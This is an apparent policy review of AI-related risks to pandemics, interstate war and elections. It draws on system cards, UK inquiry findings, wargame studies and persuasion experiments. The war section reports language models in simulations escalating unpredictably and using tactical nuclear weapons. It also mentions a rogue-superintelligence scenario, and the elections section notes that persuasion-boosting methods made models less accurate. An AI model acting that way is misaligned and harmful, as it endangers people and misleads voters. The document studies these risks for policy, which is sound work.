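Developers test their own models and publish the results in safety reports called system cards. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a written exercise with 33 biologists who had doctorates, and so far more training than the novices in the trial. Those using AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for their plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. OpenAI's 2026 findings were more modest, with GPT-5.3 Codex correctly answering 43.8% of a set of questions about laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts.

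Both companies were assessing their own products, and writing a plan is not the same as carrying out an experiment. The result with trained biologists is still more worrying than the one with novices, because trained biologists already have the practical skill that the novices lacked. AI has probably raised the risk of a deliberate attack somewhat, mostly through people who already have laboratory experience, but the evidence is too limited to say by how much.

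### Accidents in faster research

AI could also contribute to an accidental pandemic. Suppose laboratories run 1,000 experiments a year on a dangerous pathogen, and one experiment in 10,000 leads to an escape. On average, a pathogen would escape once every ten years. If AI suggests so many promising experiments that laboratories run 3,000 a year, an escape would happen about every three years, unless each experiment also became safer.

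Automation could raise or lower the danger of each experiment. Robots can't catch a disease and spread it outside the lab, but they also may not detect that an experiment is becoming dangerous. *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes automated laboratories and "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. These already spare people years of hands-on training, and within a decade they may allow research with no human involved. NTI argues that such systems need built-in safeguards, since there may be nobody present to raise the alarm.

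This argument is about how accidents could happen, and the risk is hard to quantify. The survey of 77 forecasters doesn't help much, because it grouped laboratory leaks with attacks as human-caused. Reading its 0.3% figure as the risk of terrorism overstates that risk and overlooks accidents.

### False information during an outbreak

Hallett (2024), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, credits British planners in her *Module 1 report* with recognising that a pandemic's toll depends partly on how people respond to health advice and vaccines. Even a small drop in vaccine uptake can turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine fully protects everyone who takes it. If 70% of people take it, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If rumours reduce uptake to 60%, each case leads to 1.2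 and the outbreak grows. After ten rounds of infection, an outbreak that began with 1,000 new cases per round would have about 350 per round at 70% uptake and about 6,200 at 60%.

Rumours about vaccines are much older than AI, but AI can produce them cheaply in any language and adapt them to a particular town or church. It is less clear how many people would refuse a vaccine as a result. Researchers have run trials of AI persuasion, many of them about politics, but changing someone's answer in a survey is easier than changing whether they get vaccinated. Health officials can use the same tools to answer questions at any hour, though that will help only if people trust the officials.

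### Detection and vaccines

The case for using AI as a defence is also strong. An AI system can look for unusual patterns in hospital records or news reports around the clock, which few health agencies have the staff to do. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak twelve days earlier leaves officials with an eighth as many cases to deal with, though this helps only if they act on the warning.

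AI can also help design tests, drugs and vaccines. Hong and colleagues cite recent demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work, and suggest that experts benefit more than novices because they can recognise a bad answer. If so, that favours defence, since far more trained biologists work on cures than on weapons.

Testing and manufacturing a vaccine often take longer than designing it, however. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the months between. AI would save more time against a pathogen for which nobody knows how to make a vaccine, because the design could take years. Defenders would still have to run trials and build factories, which an attacker does not need.

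### The UK's influenza plan

Before COVID-19, the UK had a good reputation for pandemic planning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that there was a 3% chance of one each year, based on three in the twentieth century, and that a reasonable worst case would kill 750,000 people. That 3% is ten times the experts' baseline estimate for a human-caused epidemic and twice their estimate for a world in which AI matches the virologists, although the estimates cover events of different sizes.

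The UK had the right category at the top of its list of risks, but its scenarios did not cover a new disease other than influenza that spread across the world, as COVID-19 did. The 2019 risk assessment had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and another for a new infectious disease other than influenza, with 200 deaths. Officials had based the second on the 2002 and 2003 outbreak of SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus.

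Hallett calls this a fundamental error. SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown that another coronavirus outbreak was possible, so she rejects some witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but the government never gave the Inquiry such a plan, and Hallett is not satisfied that it ever existed.

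The UK's 2011 strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5% of those people would die, which comes to up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. The planners also assumed that they almost certainly couldn't stop the virus from spreading, so they planned to cope with the deaths and gave little thought to preventing them. Hancock told the Inquiry that this was a bigger mistake than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus, though Hallett points out that he had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic. If Hancock is right, the plan would also have served the country badly in a severe influenza pandemic.

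The UK had a programme for dangerous infectious diseases that included testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. It was meant for small outbreaks, and officials ran it separately from pandemic planning, so nobody had prepared to do the same for millions of people. Nobody had assessed in advance how a lockdown would affect schools, businesses or public finances either. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

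The planners' focus on influenza is partly defensible. Experts throughout the Western world told them that it was the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. That constraint is real, and no planning unit could work through a list of 153 crises with five scenarios each.

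Planners can prepare for a range of outbreaks without writing a detailed plan for every disease. Hallett recommends considering outbreaks with fatality rates from perhaps 0.01% to 10% or more, and working out which measures would be proportionate to each. Scientific advisers told her that the UK should build general capabilities that it can adapt to whichever disease arrives. Large-scale contact tracing, for example, is close to a robust choice, meaning a preparation that does acceptably well across many scenarios. It would also be useful whether a pathogen came from a market, a laboratory accident or an attacker with an AI model. Past outbreaks are a particularly poor guide to such an attack, since someone who designs a pathogen has no reason to copy influenza or SARS.

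In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on the Inquiry and on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise with thousands of participants. The government now stresses five routes by which a disease can spread: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. This is a clear improvement on planning for influenza alone, though the strategy covers preparation and doesn't set out who would do what in a pandemic.

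Exercise Pegasus used only one disease, caused by an enterovirus. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. In the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness*, a ministerial statement, the government maintains that the lessons will apply to a range of diseases and ways of spreading. Officials were once just as confident that the influenza plan would work for other diseases, under the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". A second exercise, using a disease that spreads by a different route and that people can pass on before they feel ill, would test whether the confidence is better founded this time.

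## War between states

AI can make war more likely by changing what leaders expect to gain or lose by fighting, or how long they have to decide. It can also make a war more destructive once it has begun. Researchers can't run randomised trials on wars, so most of the evidence comes from past crises and from games in which people or, more recently, AI models play the role of governments.

### Three routes to war

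*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's study for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines how people could cause a catastrophe with "transformative AI", meaning systems powerful enough to reshape society. Martin considers war the biggest of the threats he examined and describes three ways it could come about.

AI could raise the stakes of a rivalry and speed up weapons development. Suppose two countries are racing to build the most advanced AI, and both believe the winner will be able to dominate the loser permanently. The country that is behind may think it has an even chance of winning a war now and almost none in three years. It then has a reason to attack soon, even if it would rather have peace. Faster weapons research adds to the pressure, because the balance of power can shift before diplomats reach an agreement. The belief is enough to cause a war, whether or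 not AI would have given the winner that much power.

AI could also produce more destructive weapons, which would make a war more severe without making it more likely. Martin examines eight military technologies. He expects AI to affect biological weapons and cyberattacks first, since much of the work is done on computers. He expects autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research next, but more than five years from now, because armed forces take a long time to develop and buy equipment. Advanced nuclear weapons, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit are the most speculative. His order is less useful for wars between states than for terrorism. He notes that states have shown little interest in biological weapons, which are hard to use in battle. Some of the technologies he expects later have also arrived early. Russia and Ukraine, for example, already use drones that can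 steer themselves to a target at the end of a flight.

Automation could also lead to war by miscalculating or by undermining nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works when each side believes that an attack would bring a devastating reply. It can fail if an automated system reports an attack that isn't happening, or leads one side to believe it could destroy the other's weapons before they are fired.

Martin's "60 Second War" scenario combines all three. The United States and China compete over Taiwan and over advanced AI, an arms race follows, and China invades. Drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberattacks and new nuclear weapons then do more damage than an ordinary nuclear war would. Martin acknowledges that most of his war scenarios need many separate things to go wrong, and he calls war only moderately plausible. He based his scores for likelihood and severity on intuition. The 2019 survey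 of researchers that he started from is not much more reliable, as the respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

He gives war priority partly because devastating wars have happened before, which sets a lower bound on the probability of another. This history is a good reason to worry about war, but it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk, since the world wars happened without AI.

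### From a warning signal to a decision

In "Catalytic Conflict", another of Martin's scenarios, tensions between NATO and Russia are already high when a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and raises a false alarm. NATO strikes first, and the fighting escalates to tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The false alarm could, for example, lead to a NATO attack if Russia responded by readying its missiles and NATO saw this without knowing the reason.

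False alarms of this kind have happened. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

Petrov had time to doubt the machine. The table uses invented figures, in minutes, to show how that time can disappear.

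| Case | Missile flight | Until the warning arrives | Staff assess it | Carrying out an order to fire back | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missiles | 30 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Faster missiles | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Faster missiles, AI assessment | 15 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A president who has fifteen minutes to decide can ask whether ground radar has detected anything, or telephone the other government. If there would be no time to decide, the government has to accept that it may lose its missiles, commit in advance to firing on any warning, or speed up the assessment. AI is an obvious way to speed it up. In this scenario it gives the president six minutes she would not otherwise have had, but she has to rely on a conclusion that nobody has had time to check.

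Even if AI makes a warning system more accurate, most of its warnings could still be false, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a real attack would come once in 10,000 years and the old system gives a false alarm once every ten years. That is 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, there are still 100 for each real attack, so about 99% of warnings are false. Officers who have gone decades without a false alarm may be more ready to believe the next one than Petrov was. A real attack is more likely during a crisis, but so is a mistake, because both sides are moving forces and looking for signs of an attack.

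Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), cites Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could also disrupt the signals rivals send each other. A government may move bombers to show that it is serious, hoping it won't have to use them. The signal works only if somebody on the other side understands it and has time to respond. If software classifies the move as preparation for an attack and nobody can tell why, the signal could start a war instead of preventing one.

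Missile submarines reduce the pressure to fire quickly, because a country that can still retaliate after losing every missile on land has no need to launch on a doubtful warning. Even AI that worked as intended would be particularly dangerous if it let one side find the other's submarines or mobile launchers, because the threatened side would again have to use its weapons quickly or risk losing them.

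### Commitments on human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. Both are political promises, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them.

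A president who orders a nuclear strike after six minutes with an AI assessment would not break the agreement between Biden and Xi, because she still controls the decision. The 2022 statement goes further and also covers the information she relies on. Neither commitment guarantees that she has time to disagree with the assessment.

Governments also have a reason to automate. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because automation reduces human control. An enemy can't hope that the system will lose its nerve, as a human leader might. Reducing human control also makes a false alarm more dangerous, because nobody is there to call off the response.

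### Language models as leaders in a crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. Over fourteen simulated days, each country chose among actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Some games began peacefully, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The study tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all now obsolete. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

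Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* used much newer models and a more dangerous starting point. Payne observed the models themselves, whereas earlier research on AI and nuclear strategy had surveyed people or theorised about how machines would reason. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

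The difference between the two results is not good evidence that models have become more warlike, because the scenarios also differed. Rivera's simulated countries could spend a fortnight trading and holding talks, while Payne's leaders were in a nuclear crisis from the start. The set-up also affected how the same model behaved. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive when there was a deadline. This is concerning because the main worry about nuclear automation is that it shortens decision time.

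Neither study measures what governments would do. No government is known to have let a chatbot decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and a model's decisions in a game put no real people at risk. Models also learn from stories and strategy papers, which tend to cover crises that escalate. Without human players in the same games, the results can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

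The studies are better evidence about the advice models would give. During a crisis, a staff officer might ask a model for options, and a president with six minutes to decide might take the first one listed. If the model's options seldom include backing down, the president may not consider it. A defence ministry would want to know how often a model suggests backing down before buying it, and could find out by running games much like Payne's with its own procedures, using its own officers for comparison.

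### A workshop in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop and its results.

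The organisers combined three uncertainties about 2030: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two) and how many developers lead the field (three). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations, favouring extreme cases because they believed governments neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at most or all mental tasks.

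| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely better than in the mid-2020s, but reliable and used everywhere | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many tasks and could improve suddenly | Accidents, arms races and people losing their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligences | Very rapid, very destructive war |
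| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the superintelligence | Human extinction or loss of power |

One group of participants considered a scenario with two state-controlled superintelligences and compared it to the Cold War. The group worried that one side would misjudge the other's strength and attack first. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also allow for a calmer outcome, in which two evenly matched powers reach a stable standoff because their AI systems accurately advise them that peace is in their interest. They think the race is most dangerous early on, before either side knows how it compares with the other.

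In one of the two versions of Hyperpower, the United States had the only superintelligence. Several participants in that group named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap became too wide. Martin's first route to war follows the same reasoning. The group added that a rival might act merely because it believed a superintelligence existed, so a company's exaggerated announcement could be dangerous.

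In the group that gave it to China, nobody identified any benefits, and some thought it would mean the end of the world. They regarded the United States as an ally that shared Canada's values. Participants at a workshop in Beijing would probably have reached a different conclusion about which version was worse and so prepared for a different war.

The workshop report lists six security risks:

- attacks by criminals, terrorists or other rogue actors using AI
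- economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly
- people gradually losing their part in decisions where AI adoption goes too far
- global war caused by competition between AI superpowers
- global tyranny by whoever controls the most powerful AI
- loss of control to a rogue superintelligence

The list includes both slow and excessive adoption of AI, and avoiding one can lead to the other. A country that keeps a slow human check on its missile warnings may fall behind a rival that removes its own. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that a country may be unable to maintain a sensible level of automation unless its competitors do too. They recommend limits on AI in key military decisions and name nuclear launch as one area where governments may need such limits.

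Their main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including one in which AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks within five years. They argue that it would be irresponsible to have no plan even if the chance of this were only 5%. That argument doesn't depend on the workshop, which could hardly have produced evidence against it, since the organisers had selected the scenarios in advance and sent participants a paper describing them. For the same reason, the appearance of superintelligence in three of the five scenarios isn't evidence that it is likely. The discussions are more informative about how a war might start.

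The middle scenario, Precarious Precipice, assumes that by 2030 AI can complete tasks that take an expert several hours or days, at least in fields such as coding. Part of this had already happened by February 2026, when leading systems could complete software tasks that take an expert about 12 hours, with a 50% success rate.

### Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, participants have to make choices while others work against them, whereas a workshop group can describe a war without anyone having to decide to start it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. The games were held between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total.

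Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions in its own words, such as poaching a rival's researchers or blockading a port. Each team also divides its research effort among the technologies available to it. Teams can keep these choices secret.

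The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using dice where the outcome is uncertain. The result depends partly on each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power (influence without force). New technologies bring problems such as disinformation or unemployment, and global stability falls if nobody deals with them. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety research.

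In many of the games, companies raced each other, governments reacted late, and American and Chinese firms sided with their own governments. Cyber espionage was widespread, and stealing an AI model could erase a lead overnight. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, came up often. In about a third of the more recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards the island. Losing access to Taiwan's chips slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

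In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race launched digital or military attacks on the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. A few games ended in nuclear war, or at least the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. They also noticed that building up cyber power was more destabilising than building up armies, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

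The better endings almost always involved cooperation. Some players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, which gave them time to check that it was safe. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that lets each state keep its independence and form of government, whoever wins the race. Such an agreement would remove the loser's strongest reason to attack, but it is hard to enforce because the winner could break its word once it had the AI. In the few games with a treaty to slow or share development, players often cheated.

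These observations can't show how likely a war is. The designers wrote rules that make stability fall when governments are slow, so a finding that slow governments are destabilising partly results from those rules. They also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to startle players, though the real pace turned out to be closer to the game's than to their estimates. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results, and a fourth colleague led the discussion of what they had seen. The facilitators completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest.

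The choice of players also affects the results. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, and most players knew more about AI than the public does. In the games, the Chinese government often seemed more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. But players from Europe and North America usually played it, so this is weak evidence about the real Chinese government. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

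The games can test a plan against people who are trying to defeat it. If a treaty fails in a game because one team hides its research, the treaty's drafters learn that they need a way to detect hidden research, however rare such cheating would be in reality. One convincing failure is enough to show this, so the biases in the sample matter much less.

No team about to deploy the most advanced AI ever delayed because of an immediate safety concern, even though many players came from backgrounds in which AI safety concerns are well known and facilitators in almost every game explicitly offered the option of waiting. The pauses that helped came earlier, while there was still time to negotiate. Real leaders might be more cautious because they would have far more to lose, but they would also have a real rival close behind.

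## Failed elections

An election fails if officials can't hold the vote, can't count it, or can't get the losers to accept the result. By this definition, a lie that sways voters is harmful, but even if it changes who wins, it makes the election fail only if people discover or suspect the manipulation and reject the result.

### Where AI can interfere

Officials can't hold a proper vote if an attacker locks them out of the voter roll, or if voters go to the wrong place. AI makes both easier to attempt. It can write a convincing email asking a county clerk for her password, or thousands of texts telling voters in their own language that their polling station has moved. On the day of the US midterm elections in November 2026, some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, reported texts with false polling-place changes. According to AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about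 Election Day voting*, it was unclear who had sent them and whether the sender meant to deceive anyone. AI mainly makes such texts easier to write and adapt, though people can write them without it.

Chatbots can also misdirect voters without anyone intending it. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that fewer than half pointed people to their state's official election website. An answer that leaves out the website can still be correct, so this figure isn't an error rate.

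Either an attack or an ordinary fault could disable the scanners that count ballots. In Westchester County, New York, scanners rejected paper ballots on the same election day because of a program update made after testing. People kept voting, and poll workers put the ballots in emergency bags to be counted later. An attacker who caused this fault would only have delayed the count, because the county still had the paper ballots.

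Still, the delay prompted social media posts blaming Democrats for the breakdown, although the Republican congressman on the ballot said he saw no foul play. The losing side can use accusations like these to reject a result, and AI can be used to forge recordings that support them. People can also dismiss genuine evidence by claiming it was made with AI. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely said this about a photograph of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. People could dismiss an official's footage of an honest count in the same way. Judges who hear election disputes also have to deal with forgeries.

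Chatbots are only partly useful for checking such claims. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American law and policy group, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud. But most couldn't recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated it themselves, so they may not alert a voter who uploads a fake video of someone rigging a voting machine.

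### How well chatbots persuade

Two large studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 measured how far a conversation with AI can shift political views. In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. In the United States, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they already had firm opinions of both candidates.

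Lin and colleagues report that these effects are larger than those of typical video adverts. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the same would happen in a real campaign. A warning might make some people more resistant, but people who agree to such a conversation also pay more attention to it than they would to an advert.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion about policies rather than candidates. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted opinions by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the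 same model. Of the eight strategies tested, giving people facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

More worryingly, the study found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. The researchers also raised a small, freely available model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model from August 2024. A company's safeguards on its best chatbot won't stop a campaign or foreign government that can do the same on its own computers.

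*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint that has since been updated, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The team, which included several of the same researchers, paid members of the public to discuss British policy by text with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for a group of ordinary people, who were offered a smaller bonus. The debaters among the persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

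| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

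When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI also raised more than three times as much as the canvassers did. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they are real behaviour, but giving a few pence is a much smaller commitment than voting.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

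### Why a persuasive conversation may not change a result

A 13-point shift on a scale of agreement doesn't mean that 13% of people change their vote. Someone who moves from 30 to 43 out of 100 on a housing policy still disagrees with it, and may base their vote on another issue.

A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. Suppose a million people vote, a campaign persuades 20,000 of them to spend 15 minutes with its chatbot, and one in twenty of those, or 1,000 people, then switches to its candidate. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. If the conversations took place months before the election and the effect on votes faded as much as the effect on attitudes did in the follow-up, the margin would move by only about 300 votes. The other side may also be running a chatbot, which would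 cancel some of that.

These numbers are invented, and a campaign that reached half the electorate in the final week would do much better. But the experiments paid people to take part, and few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot for fifteen minutes without being paid. Voters who use a general-purpose chatbot every day are easier to reach, so the company that runs it has more influence than any single campaign could buy.

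In a very close election, even a small effect from AI persuasion could change the result. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Probably nobody could prove or disprove that AI persuasion had decided an election that close, so a losing candidate could blame AI whether or not it had made any difference.

### Romania's annulled vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his publicity came from TikTok. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described thousands of coordinated accounts, paid influencers and more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote.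 The run-off was due that weekend, and Romanians abroad had already started voting.

Officials had held and counted the vote, and the same court had confirmed the first-round result four days before annulling it. The court objected to the campaign, including undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. The evidence that AI played a part is thin. The documents mostly described coordinated accounts and paid promotion, both of which predate chatbots, and nobody has shown how many votes any of it changed. Romanian journalists later reported that another party had paid for some of the TikTok publicity that ended up helping Georgescu.

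Supporters of the ruling thought that voters couldn't choose freely in a campaign that broke the rules on this scale. Even Elena Lasconi, who had qualified to face Georgescu in the run-off, condemned it as an attack on democracy. It is hard to say she was wrong without an estimate of how much the manipulation affected the vote. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won with about 54% of the vote. His opponent, George Simion, conceded and then asked the court to annul that result too, alleging foreign interference, but the court refused. Annulling an election on these grounds gives later losers an argument to copy, and as AI-made content becomes common, they will nearly always be able to find some to cite.

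### The elections of 2024 and 2026

PolitiFact reported that AI did not play an outsized role in misinformation about the 2024 American election, although many people had expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) to disrupt that year's elections. It found that people who wanted to deceive mostly used old methods, such as staged or mislabelled pictures. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Their sample consisted of cases journalists had noticed, so it provides little evidence about private messages or conversations with chatbots.

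AI was much more common in the 2026 midterms. By early September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political adverts that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts the final spending at at least $187 million. Over 90% of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

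Those losses don't show that the adverts failed, since the candidates might have lost by more without them. Campaign strategists think the adverts didn't sway voters, but no experiment has tested this. Many of the adverts were obvious fantasies, such as one with Democrats hiding in a Trojan horse, so they are weak evidence about the effect of fakes that people believe. One Republican strategist expects the next step to be adverts aimed at individuals based on their online behaviour. The *Science* study gives some reason to doubt that this will help much, though it tested personal tailoring only in conversations.

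Other uses were covert. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes videos that misused real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic Senate candidates, Sherrod Brown and James Talarico, the latter of whom won his race. A forensics expert judged that AI had probably generated or altered both videos, and another researcher linked them to a Russian network that had been active in 2024. X removed the original posts, but copies remained, some with hundreds of shares.

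One of the most widely shared fraud claims needed no AI. On election day, a user with fewer than 3,000 followers claimed that the FBI had found 20,000 fake Democratic ballots in a Houston warehouse. The post got more than 400,000 views on X, according to UA.News' *FBI Debunks False Claim of 20,000 Stolen Ballots in Texas* (2026). Its three pictures were real but unrelated photographs of an FBI vehicle in Georgia, a storage company's building and San Francisco ballots, according to UA.News' *FBI refutes claim of 20,000 fake ballots in Houston*. The FBI denied the story the same day.

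Fraud claims then dwindled. Chopra and Schmidt (2026), in *US pro-Trump election deniers crash against 'blue tsunami'*, partly credit Trump, who had accepted his party's heavy defeat. But on 9 November he called the election dishonest, blaming voting machines and large batches of early votes. He offered no evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*, and officials across the country had reported largely trouble-free voting. At least this president did not need a forged video to claim fraud, though one would have been convenient. AI probably matters more to less powerful people who want to be convinced, or to convince others.

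### Arizona's exercise

In December 2023 Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held a two-day tabletop exercise in Mesa for the people who run the state's elections. Brennan Center's *A Case Study from Arizona* describes what the organisers, whom the centre helped, put in front of officials from 14 of the 15 counties. Each event required a decision:

- Emails and texts that seemed to come from the state's election security office asked for login details. Should staff provide them?
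- A cloned voice of a state official told counties to keep polling stations open because of a court order that didn't exist. Should they stay open?
- AI-made photographs on social media appeared to show an election official committing a crime. Who should respond, and how?

The organisers made all of this with free or cheap tools that required no special skill. Most participants didn't learn which material was fake until the end of the second day. By then many had begun asking callers to prove who they were, and had set up group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police to confirm what they were hearing.

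The version Fontes ran for journalists in May 2024 dealt more with money. Macdonald-Evoy (2024) played an official in the fictional Citrus County who had to choose between better cybersecurity and more staff training on a shrinking budget. During the discussion, participants learned that a campaign to increase turnout was using a chatbot that gave voters wrong information.

After the December exercise, the organisers wrote a training document for election officials, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). The state held further exercises before the 2024 election. The simplest change, confirming an unusual instruction through a separate channel before acting on it, was probably the most useful. Nobody appears to have measured whether the counties kept this up. But courts sometimes do order polling stations to stay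 open, and an official who waits too long to confirm such an order will turn voters away illegally.

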